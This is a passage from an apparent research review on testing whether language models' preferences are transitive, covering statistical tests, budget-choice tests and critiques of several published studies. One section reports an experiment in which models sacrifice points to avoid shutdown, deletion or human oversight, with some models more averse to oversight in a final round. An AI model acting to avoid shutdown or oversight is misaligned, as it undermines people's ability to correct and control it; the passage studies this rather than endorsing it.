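- P(B,C) = Φ(1/√8.5) = 0.63
- P(A,C) = Φ(2/√8.5) = 0.75

Strong transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 0.84. P(A,C) is lower than that because the value of C varies so much that C sometimes beats even A. C might be a vaguely described outcome that the model interprets differently each time.

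Separate variances can't violate weak transitivity, because A beats B at least half the time exactly when A's mean is at least as high as B's, and the means form a ranking. They can't violate moderate transitivity either. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and the square root for A and C is at most the sum of the other two square roots, so the ratio of gap to square root for A and C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios.

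Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity. This is true of the models they define, in which every option has the same distribution of noise, but not of the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit. A violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but not one with unequal noise.

Fitting either model can't directly show a cycle, because the fitted scores always form a ranking. A poor fit shows that something is wrong, but not whether a cycle is the cause.

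### A ranking that changes between answers

A model may also follow one ranking in one answer and a different ranking in the next. Any ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". It can't agree with all three or with none of them, since either would be a cycle. The average over a mixture of rankings must therefore lie between one and two:

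1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

The upper limit is the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to Tversky's data, with P(C,A) replacing 1 − P(A,C). The lower limit is the same inequality for a cycle in the opposite direction. With three options, any probabilities within these limits fit some mixture of rankings.

The adviser who teaches in three buildings follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, so all three probabilities are 2/3 and their sum is 2, exactly the upper limit. A model that answered this way would also show a majority cycle and fail weak transitivity, but it would pass the mixture test.

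Passing the mixture test doesn't prove that a mixture of rankings produced the answers. A model with a cyclic preference that it follows in two thirds of its answers would give the same three numbers as a mixture. If a cycle is equally strong on all three pairs, the test can detect it only when the model follows it more than two thirds of the time.

A model can satisfy weak transitivity and still fail the mixture test. Suppose it picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and A over C 55 per cent of the time. The majority choices fit the ranking ABC, so weak transitivity holds. But the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.25, which is above the mixture test's limit of 2. If every answer came from a ranking, B would come before A in 10 per cent of the rankings and C before B in 10 per cent, so A would have to come before C in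 at least 80 per cent.

If an experimenter asked this model about each pair once, its answers would form a cycle 37 per cent of the time, more often than coin flips would. The model could produce this many cycles without having a cyclic preference if it ranks the options ABC but makes far more errors when it compares A with C, perhaps because those two are hardest to compare.

The two tests make different assumptions about why answers vary. Weak transitivity allows errors on any pair as long as the error rate stays below one half, while the mixture test assumes that answers vary only because the ranking changes. For up to five options, any choices that satisfy moderate transitivity also pass the mixture test, so the mixture test can fail only when moderate transitivity does.

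With more than five options, checking every triple is not enough, because choice probabilities can satisfy the inequality for every triple and still not fit any mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, so they listed all 5,040 rankings and searched by computer for nonnegative weights, summing to one, that reproduced the 21 choice probabilities exactly. This method soon becomes impractical, since ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings.

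### What averaging does to the tests

Experimenters often average choice probabilities over orders, wordings or whole sets of questions before testing them. Wasson and colleagues show that this averaging can make a failing model pass the mixture test. The reverse can't happen, because an average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings.

With weak transitivity, averaging can go wrong in both directions. Their example has two sets of answers:

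| | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | ranking ABC |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | ranking BCA |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | cycle |

If the two sets came from the two ways of ordering the options, averaging would turn an order effect into an apparent cycle.

### Allowing for a limited number of answers

These conditions apply to a model's true choice probabilities. If experimenters can read those probabilities directly, they can check each condition without a statistical test, at least for the prompt they used. If they have to sample answers, they also have to decide whether an apparent violation is due to chance.

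Researchers usually assume that weak transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Toyoda points out that finding none doesn't show that weak transitivity holds, because the experiment may have been too small. For instance, a model that picks A over C 45 per cent of the time will still pick A more often than C in about a quarter of experiments with 20 answers.

Toyoda's test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails and rejects that assumption only if the data make it implausible. Suppose the majority choices fit the ranking ABC. There are two ways to turn this into a cycle: reverse the choice between A and C, or reverse both of the other choices. For each pair, the test measures the evidence against a reversal as

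2n[x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x)],

where n is the number of answers and x is the winner's share. The test then takes either the figure for A and C or the sum of the other two figures, whichever is smaller. For a 5 per cent error rate, the result must exceed about 4.23.

This standard is demanding. If a model picks the higher-ranked option in 60 out of 100 answers on every pair, the result is 4.03, just short of what is required. With more than three options, every triple has to pass, so one close result can prevent a positive verdict. Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, far more than the 20 to 50 answers that Buchanan and Foster collected from closed models. An earlier test by other researchers assumes that no pair is close to 50–50. In Toyoda's simulations with two evenly split pairs, that test wrongly classified choices as transitive increasingly often as the data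 grew. This would be a serious weakness with language models, because averaging often produces ties.

In their earlier work on Llama models, Song and colleagues instead used *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are under a transitive model and under an unrestricted model. They treated a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

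With fewer options, this method can provide less evidence for weak transitivity. With three options, weak transitivity allows three quarters of all possible combinations of choice probabilities. If all combinations are equally plausible beforehand, the ratio can never exceed 4/3, however many answers the experimenter collects. With the five gambles that Song and colleagues used, weak transitivity allows only 12 per cent of the combinations, so the ratio can reach about 8.

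Strong transitivity needs another approach, because sampling error can easily reverse the order of two similar probabilities. Chawla and colleagues first rank the options by their average share of wins. For each triple in that order, they calculate how far P(A,C) falls below the larger of the other two probabilities, counting zero if it doesn't. In the Thurstone example above, the shortfall is 0.09. They then average the shortfalls over all triples.

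To estimate the average shortfall that noise alone would produce, they fit a curve in which the choice probability never falls as the gap in average wins grows. They use this curve to simulate the experiment 1,000 times and compare the real shortfall with the simulated ones. Because the simulated options are spaced like the real ones, this method avoids the main problem with a raw cycle rate. However, it assumes equal noise for all options, and the step from hidden scores to average wins is only approximate when the scores are widely spread.

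### Choices from a budget

Economists use a different test, in which the chooser divides a budget between goods as prices change. If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, the choice reveals a preference for the first. If basket 1 is revealed preferred to basket 2, and basket 2 to basket 3, then basket 1 also counts as revealed preferred to basket 3.

The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) forbids contradictions in these chains. If basket 1 is revealed preferred to basket 2, then basket 1 must not have been strictly cheaper when the shopper bought basket 2.

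Suppose a model spends $10 on four apples and two loaves of bread when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1. When the prices are swapped, it spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost $8. The model has chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, which violates GARP.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses Afriat's theorem to explain why GARP is a complete test of whether a given set of choices maximises some utility function. The theorem states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, rising with the quantity of goods, that every chosen basket maximises within its budget. A model that passes could still be maximising a terrible utility function.

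GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so researchers often also report an *efficiency index* (in full, the critical cost efficiency index). To calculate it, they count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e, up to 1, that remove the contradictions. In the example, the rejected basket cost 80 per cent of the budget each time, so the index is 0.8.

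An index of 1 doesn't guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP. Suppose apples and loaves both cost $1 and a model buys five of each for $10. Later, when apples cost $2, it buys eight apples and two loaves for $18, although the first basket would have cost $15. The second basket would have cost $10 at the original prices, so the model has violated GARP. But any reduction in e makes the second basket unaffordable at those prices and removes the violation, so the index is 1.

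Round prices make such ties more likely. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range almost always avoids the problem if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question. Other indices measure how much money someone could extract from the contradictions. They are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a small change in the chosen baskets can change them abruptly.

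The best-known result of this kind for language models is now mainly of historical interest. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget questions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. GPT-3.5's average efficiency was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments.

Andrews accepts that the experiment could detect violations well enough for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Tests with more goods would be harder to pass. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two baskets, so the test can't find a three-way cycle without one. A model can also satisfy GARP perfectly by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its money on each good or always spending everything on the cheaper good.

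The choice of budgets also affects whether contradictions can appear. If everything affordable under one budget costs strictly less than the other budget allows, two choices that each spend the full budget cannot contradict each other. A high efficiency score is therefore more informative if the researchers also report how often random choices would be inconsistent on the same questions.

### What each measure detects and misses

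Cycles, order effects and preferential gaps can each affect several of these measures, so the table applies only once the experimenter has checked for effects of order and wording.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate among triples | How often choices form a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips | Whether the options were easy to tell apart, and whether the cycles come from noise |
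| Weak stochastic transitivity | Majority choices that fit no ranking | Inconsistency that leaves the majorities in order, as with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55; whether a violation comes from a cycle, a mixture of rankings or a preferential gap |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Choices that don't fit a single noisy ranking with equal noise | Whether the cause is a cycle, a mixture of rankings or one option with an unusually variable value |
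| Bradley–Terry or Thurstone scores | How far apart the options are, and how well one ranking predicts the choices | Cycles, because the fitted scores always form a ranking |
| Mixture test | Choice probabilities that no mixture of transitive rankings can produce | Cycles that the model follows no more than two thirds of the time; whether a failure comes from a single ranking with uneven errors |
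| GARP | Any contradiction between budget choices and maximising a utility function | How serious the contradiction is, and whether a simple habit explains a pass |
| Efficiency index | How much of the budget one must disregard to remove the contradictions | Violations that depend on exact ties, and whether the budgets gave the model a real chance to fail |

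## Whether models rank outcomes consistently

The two main studies of this question report different results, and much of the difference comes from what each team counted as an inconsistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found almost no preference cycles in the largest models they tested. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the same list, made each one slightly better or worse, and found inconsistencies in about 40 per cent of their tests.

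### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a carbon tax. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and required it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually collected ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The team started with a random selection of pairs, fitted a Thurstone model to the answers, and then asked mainly about pairs whose fitted scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few earlier questions.

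Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fewer preference cycles, and the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. As MMLU scores rose, the values fitted to each model's choices also became better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

More capable models also made more lopsided choices, which the team treats as a sign of completeness. This is weak evidence, because forced choice can hide preferential gaps. The team also notes that a model's answers could be firm but still random from one pair to the next.

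Ajayi and colleagues object that utility functions come cheap, since one can fit scores to almost any fixed set of choices. The more interesting evidence is therefore whether the scores predict anything else. Mazeika and colleagues report three such results, each stronger in more capable models:

- The score of a lottery came close to the average score of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.
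- A simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activity predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted scores did.
- On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

The last figure also means that they often named something else.

The team used the scores to estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such an estimate is worth quoting only if the ranking behind it stays the same when the question changes.

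### Order and wording

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B". When the team averaged the answers from both orders, the fitted scores predicted held-out choices much better.

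A plain bias towards "A" would produce the same results, because it would decide only close comparisons and averaging would cancel it. The example can't rule out a preferential gap either. Ruling one out requires testing a small improvement, such as raising the $3,000 to $3,100, but the example uses $10,000, which is more than three times as much.

Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is in individual tests. Wasson and colleagues gave each of five models 12 sets of choices, using six groups of moral wrongs, each presented in two orders. The majority choices fitted a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. Yet averaging each model's 12 sets gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad.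 For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets.

Mazeika and colleagues did less averaging than this, since they combined two orders of the same question and not different examples of the same kind of wrong. The two teams' results are also closer than they look, because each of Wasson and colleagues' sets contains 35 triples and fails if even one is cyclic. If each of the 24 failing sets had only one cyclic triple, the overall cycle rate would be 1.1 per cent.

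To test the effect of wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the labels and placed the question among software-engineering logs. They ran these tests only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the fitted scores correlated strongly across all versions.

Scores from two versions can correlate strongly even when many close options change order. If each version adds independent errors a third as large as the spread of the true scores, the two sets of scores will still have a correlation of 0.9. In a list of 500 outcomes, errors of that size would reorder neighbouring outcomes but leave the asteroid impact near the bottom.

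Wording matters far more in some tasks. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures the smallest share of comparisons one would have to discard to get a consistent ranking. That share was 0.2 per cent when the prompt asked which of two numbers the model would put first, but a third when it asked which number the model personally preferred.

That third needn't consist of cycles. The measure counts each order of a pair as a separate comparison, so if the answer flips with the order, one of the two comparisons always counts as inconsistent. Flips in two thirds of the pairs would be enough to produce the whole third. The question that got more consistent answers may also have a right answer, because a model can treat "put first" as a request for numerical order.

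### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues looked for inconsistency among outcomes that are close together. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and built a "ladder" for each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. One ladder runs from a person feeling faint contentment to that person feeling the most intense happiness of their life, each for ten minutes.

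Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 candidates. To survive, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 picked the better of two steps at least 95 per cent of the time.
- It put all seven steps in the intended order.
- It didn't find strong evidence that the steps changed something besides the intended property.

The last test was lenient because the team kept ladders with inconclusive results unless they failed another test. Only nine ladders passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive.

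The team tested 16 configurations of ten models, counting reasoning on and reasoning off as separate configurations. When both options came from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The rate is high partly because GPT-5.5 had already removed ladders with a doubtful order.

The main experiment compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder. Each model answered each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, which gave each step a win rate against each alternative. If a model prefers each step to the one below it, the win rate against a fixed alternative shouldn't fall as the steps get better. Each model produced 3,000 curves showing how the win rate changed from step to step, and on average only 59.5 per cent of them never fell.

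On a companion website, Ajayi and colleagues give an example from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model had to choose between each step of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

The table below gives the share of curves that never fell, and the share with a statistically significant rise across the seven steps.

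| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Significant rise, reasoning off | Significant rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
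| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the average score was 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species, 40 per cent for religion and 38 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But religion had only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so the pattern could be due to how well a few ladders were written.

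### What a falling curve means

Suppose a model picks step 4 over the alligator 80 per cent of the time, but step 5 over the alligator only 70 per cent of the time. The curve fails the test because the win rate has fallen. But there is no majority cycle, because the model usually prefers step 5 to step 4 and both of them to the alligator. A majority cycle requires the win rate to fall from above 50 per cent to below it, for example from 60 to 40 per cent. The website illustrates incoherence with a majority cycle, but the 59.5 per cent figure also includes falls that don't create one.

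A real drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would still be inconsistent. If the model picks step 5 over step 4 in 99 per cent of direct comparisons, the drop violates strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues found violations of this condition in every model and dataset they tested. The drop also fails the mixture test, because 0.99 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.09, above the limit of 1.

A measured drop may also be due to chance. If a model's true win rates on two neighbouring steps are 0.50 and 0.55, and it gives 20 independent answers for each, the better step will score lower about 32 per cent of the time. The risk of a false drop grows over a whole ladder. Suppose a coherent model's true win rate rises from 0.35 to 0.65 in steps of 0.05. It passes only if its measured win rate never falls between neighbouring steps. The chance of avoiding a fall on just three of these pairs (steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and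 5 and 6) is about 0.68³, or 31 per cent, so the model would fail on more than two thirds of its curves.

But Ajayi and colleagues ran every trial at a temperature of zero, so the 20 answers weren't independent. A hosted model's answers can still vary at that setting, but the ten trials in each order will usually all give the same answer, so most win rates will be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. This makes chance a much less convincing explanation for the falls.

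The setting also magnifies small differences. Suppose that in one order the model gives the ladder's step a probability of 0.51 at step 4 and 0.49 at step 5. It will choose the ladder's step all ten times at step 4 and never at step 5, so a change of two percentage points makes the overall win rate drop by half. Ajayi and colleagues write that the models commit decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1, but at this setting even a very weak preference can produce such win rates.

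The curve could also go up and down because the model has a preferential gap between ten minutes of human happiness and an alligator's life but must choose one each time.

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection that their test is too strict, so they also measured the general trend. One measure, the isotonic R², shows how closely a curve fits the nearest curve that moves in only one direction, with 1 as a perfect fit. It averaged 0.932. 77.2 per cent of curves rose significantly, and a ladder's steps helped to predict held-out choices for about 95 per cent of the ladders tested across all models. The team concludes that models respond to the quality of an outcome but don't keep its versions in order.

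These measures rule out that the models were ignoring the ladders, but they don't show that the falls are large. The paper's own example of a failing curve rises from 0.10 to 0.90 with one dip from 0.50 to 0.48, and its isotonic R² is 0.9996. Isotonic R² also accepts either direction, so a curve that falls all the way gets a perfect score. The significance test has the opposite weakness to the strict test. It treats the 20 answers as separate pieces of evidence, so ten copies of one answer can make a single change look like a significant trend.

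Flat curves make it harder to rank the models. A model that picks the fixed alternative over all seven steps has a curve that never falls, so it passes. This can be sensible if the alternative is much better, but it doesn't show whether the model can keep the steps in order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves that rose significantly, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. GPT-5.4 Nano, with reasoning off, had the lowest pass rate apart from GLM-4.5 Base, but 86.1 per cent of its curves rose significantly. Their pass rates may differ partly because Opus rarely changed its answer along a ladder, while Nano often did.

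An appendix defines several measures that could separate large reversals from small ones, including a count of reversals too large for sampling error to explain. The paper gives no results for them, and at a temperature of zero they would also treat repeated answers as independent. A better test would sample at a temperature of 1, or use the probabilities directly, and report how often a curve drops from above one half to below it.

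Even on the strict measure, the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks from their headline figures. A seven-step curve can fall at six points. If every failing curve fell only once, the curves would fall at just 7 per cent of these points, and many of those falls would not create a majority cycle. The steps are also close together by design, whereas most triples drawn from a list of 500 varied outcomes include an easy comparison. A model could therefore have a cycle rate below 1 per cent on the long list and still be erratic on the ladders.

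### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also varied the strength of one option, but used consequences for the model itself. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, human oversight or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The team tested eight models in each scenario, for 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each level.

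They counted only five of the 48 combinations as showing meaningful coherence. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the points more often as a restriction on its capabilities grew. The other four had a sharp switching point. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

The definitions account for much of the low count. The prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise points, so a model that always chose three points was following instructions, but the team classed it as showing no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 almost always took the three points in five scenarios. In the deletion scenario, it stopped taking them as soon as there was any risk. One simple ranking explains all six results, with deletion worse than losing points and the other penalties not bad enough to matter. Under the team's definitions, however, they count as one coherent result and five failures.

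The standard for a smooth response was as strict as the ladder test's. The share of GPT-4o's answers that took the three points varied by 90 percentage points as the capability restriction grew, and the trend was highly significant. The team still classed the trade-off as weak because the share didn't move in the same direction at every level. With 50 answers per level, chance alone could cause a small reversal.

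The team also tested whether models avoided shutdown only to keep earning points, by adding a sentence saying that this was the final round, which should remove that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power, as expected, but unexpectedly became more averse to oversight. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the team took as partial support for the strategic explanation. But the slope only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and the loss of significance may be due to the smaller sample, since the final-round test used ten answers per level instead of 50.

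*Beyond Mimicry* is better evidence about which threats affect a model's choices than about whether its preferences are transitive. The experiment never included a choice between two threats, so it couldn't reveal a cycle such as preferring shutdown to oversight, oversight to deletion, and deletion to shutdown.

### Scale and reasoning

Over a wide enough range of capability, more capable models produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found this in 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each model had to carry out the task it chose. On a set of Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67.

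Some of this trend reflects order effects. Each model saw each pair once, in a random order, so a model that always picked the first option would have produced cycles in a quarter of triples. When the team left out models with a strong position bias, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. On a set of professional tasks, it was only −0.25 and no longer significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures with all models included, because they regard a model as incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from its values. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will answer a question asked once, but it doesn't show that the preferences themselves become more transitive.

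Model size seems to matter less for consistency among recent models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility-fitting procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted scores predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The figure was 93.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and ranged from 93.4 to 95.6 per cent for the others. A consistent ranking may be weak evidence of motivation. Wang and colleagues note that when Zhou and Ackerman tried to use these preferences to make models work harder, they found no reliable effect.

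Ajayi and colleagues go further, arguing that coherence doesn't come from scale. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. Their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by exam scores across models of very different quality, while Ajayi and colleagues mainly compared three sizes of one recent model. And if flat curves pass more easily, the pass rate may not be the right measure for either claim.

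Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, probably increases consistency, but the size of the effect is unclear. GLM-4.5 Base, which had no post-training, passed on 10.1 per cent of curves, compared with 79.5 per cent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid with reasoning off. But the team scored the two models differently, using the base model's probabilities and the hybrid's answers at a temperature of zero. Seven exact probabilities will almost never be equal, and even a tiny dip fails the test. The hybrid's repeated answers often produce level stretches, which pass.

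The evidence on reasoning is better, because the same model can be compared with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate in five of six models, by between 2 and 33 percentage points, and the weakest model gained the most. The sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, lost almost nine points. But the share of curves with a significant rise fell in all six models. Reasoning may therefore have raised some pass rates by making models give the same answer along the whole ladder.

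Two details of the set-up make the gains harder to interpret. The prompt for the reasoning runs also included an instruction for the model to take its time, so the wording changed along with the reasoning setting. The GPT-5.4 models, which gained the most, had a limit of 150 or 200 output tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models with reasoning on.

Reasoning also helps with factual comparisons, which have checkable answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares models' answers about which of two things is larger with the numbers they give for each. Reasoning made Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent with their own numbers, but some inconsistencies remained. In many of the reasoning texts the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before producing any numbers, then use the numbers to justify it.

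Reasoning may explain part of why more capable models were more consistent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, none of the six least capable models used reasoning, while each of the six most capable either always used it or could use it when needed. Comparing the experiment's 20 models therefore can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of reasoning before choosing.

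## Whether cycles come from one noisy ranking or several rankings

The same cyclic answers can have at least four causes, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. The model may have one ranking and make random errors. It may have several rankings and follow a different one from answer to answer. It may compare options on different features in different pairs, as Tversky thought his students did. Or it may have no ranking and answer according to something irrelevant, such as position or wording.

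Comparing options pair by pair can produce a cycle without any error. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives an example with three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes:

- X pays $15, $15 or $3
- Y pays $10, $10 or $10
- Z pays $27, $5 or $5

Someone can follow one fixed rule and still make choices that no ranking fits. For example, a person who always picks the gamble more likely to pay the higher prize will choose X over Y (X pays more two times in three), Y over Z (also two in three) and Z over X (five in nine).

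When 100 people chose between these gambles twice, nobody gave this cycle both times, but 26 people gave the opposite cycle both times. After allowing for random errors and differences between people's rankings, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of 11 similar triples. His statistical model fitted the answers to this triple badly, so its estimate that half the people had a cyclic preference is unreliable. Still, some human cycles seem to be real, at least with gambles designed to produce them.

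### The case for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models have several rankings. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compare every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life.

The models violate strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out a single ranking with equal noise in each of the eight combinations of wording and order. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the typical excess over chance ranged from 2.6 percentage points per triple in GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 in OLMo 3 7B.

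The team then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, ranking k applies with probability π_k. The answer is then a coin flip with probability α_k, which allows for a model that can't decide, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule with that ranking's own scores θ:

P(A,B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + e^−(θ_Ak − θ_Bk))].

The result can be summarised as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ_k π_k log π_k), where π_k is the weight of ranking k. This number equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. People's answers to the same dilemmas, pooled across respondents, gave three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, so the effective number was about 2.6.

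| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

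An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge properly.

Some of the fitted rankings make sense. Gemma 4 31B's only moral ranking favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, much like the largest human ranking. The second human ranking favours doctors and executives. The factual rankings look more like confusion. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking puts it 41st and two others put it third.

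Adding rankings always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the team also tested predictions. They hid all the answers about a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

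### What the mixture leaves unexplained

The gains were small on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one ranking there, but in their table five of the seven models had an effective number above 1.6 on jokes, and OLMo 3 7B reached 4.86 on cities. The extra rankings on those tasks seem to add little that helps with new pairs.

In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00. With only one ranking, the formula above always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the choices in all eight cases violated it in every combination of wording and order. For Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, one of the eight, the mixture model therefore doesn't explain the violations that motivated it.

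The high numbers are also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five rankings, so it might have been higher without that cap. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The comparison also omits an important possibility, that Denver's position varies because the model has one ranking in which Denver's value is unusually uncertain. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit allows for this by giving each option its own variance, and the strong-transitivity test doesn't reject that model. The test is relevant to models with equal noise, such as the one in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fixes every option's variance at 1.

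A majority cycle would rule out both versions. GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman look like a majority cycle. But the published results give only average shortfalls from strong transitivity and don't count majority cycles, so it isn't clear how often unequal noise would fail to explain the choices.

Percentages for separate pairs can't show whether each answer came from a ranking. For studies of people, Birnbaum recommends asking about all three pairs in the same round and studying the combinations of answers.

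This doesn't help when a language model gets each question in a new conversation. Its answers are then independent, so the frequency of any combination is the product of the frequencies for the separate pairs. Asking all three questions in one conversation would give more information, but earlier answers could influence later ones. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity, but haven't yet done so.

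### Seven moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues found much less support for a mixture of rankings in their 12 sets of moral choices per model (six groups of wrongs, each in two orders). Each group had seven wrongs, each described in a single sentence, such as one about a man whipping his pony. The team turned reasoning off and read the answer probabilities directly, so there was no sampling error.

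For each set, they tested whether the majority choices fitted one ranking, whether the model followed one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair, and whether any mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities.

| Model | One ranking, by majority | One ranking, at 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
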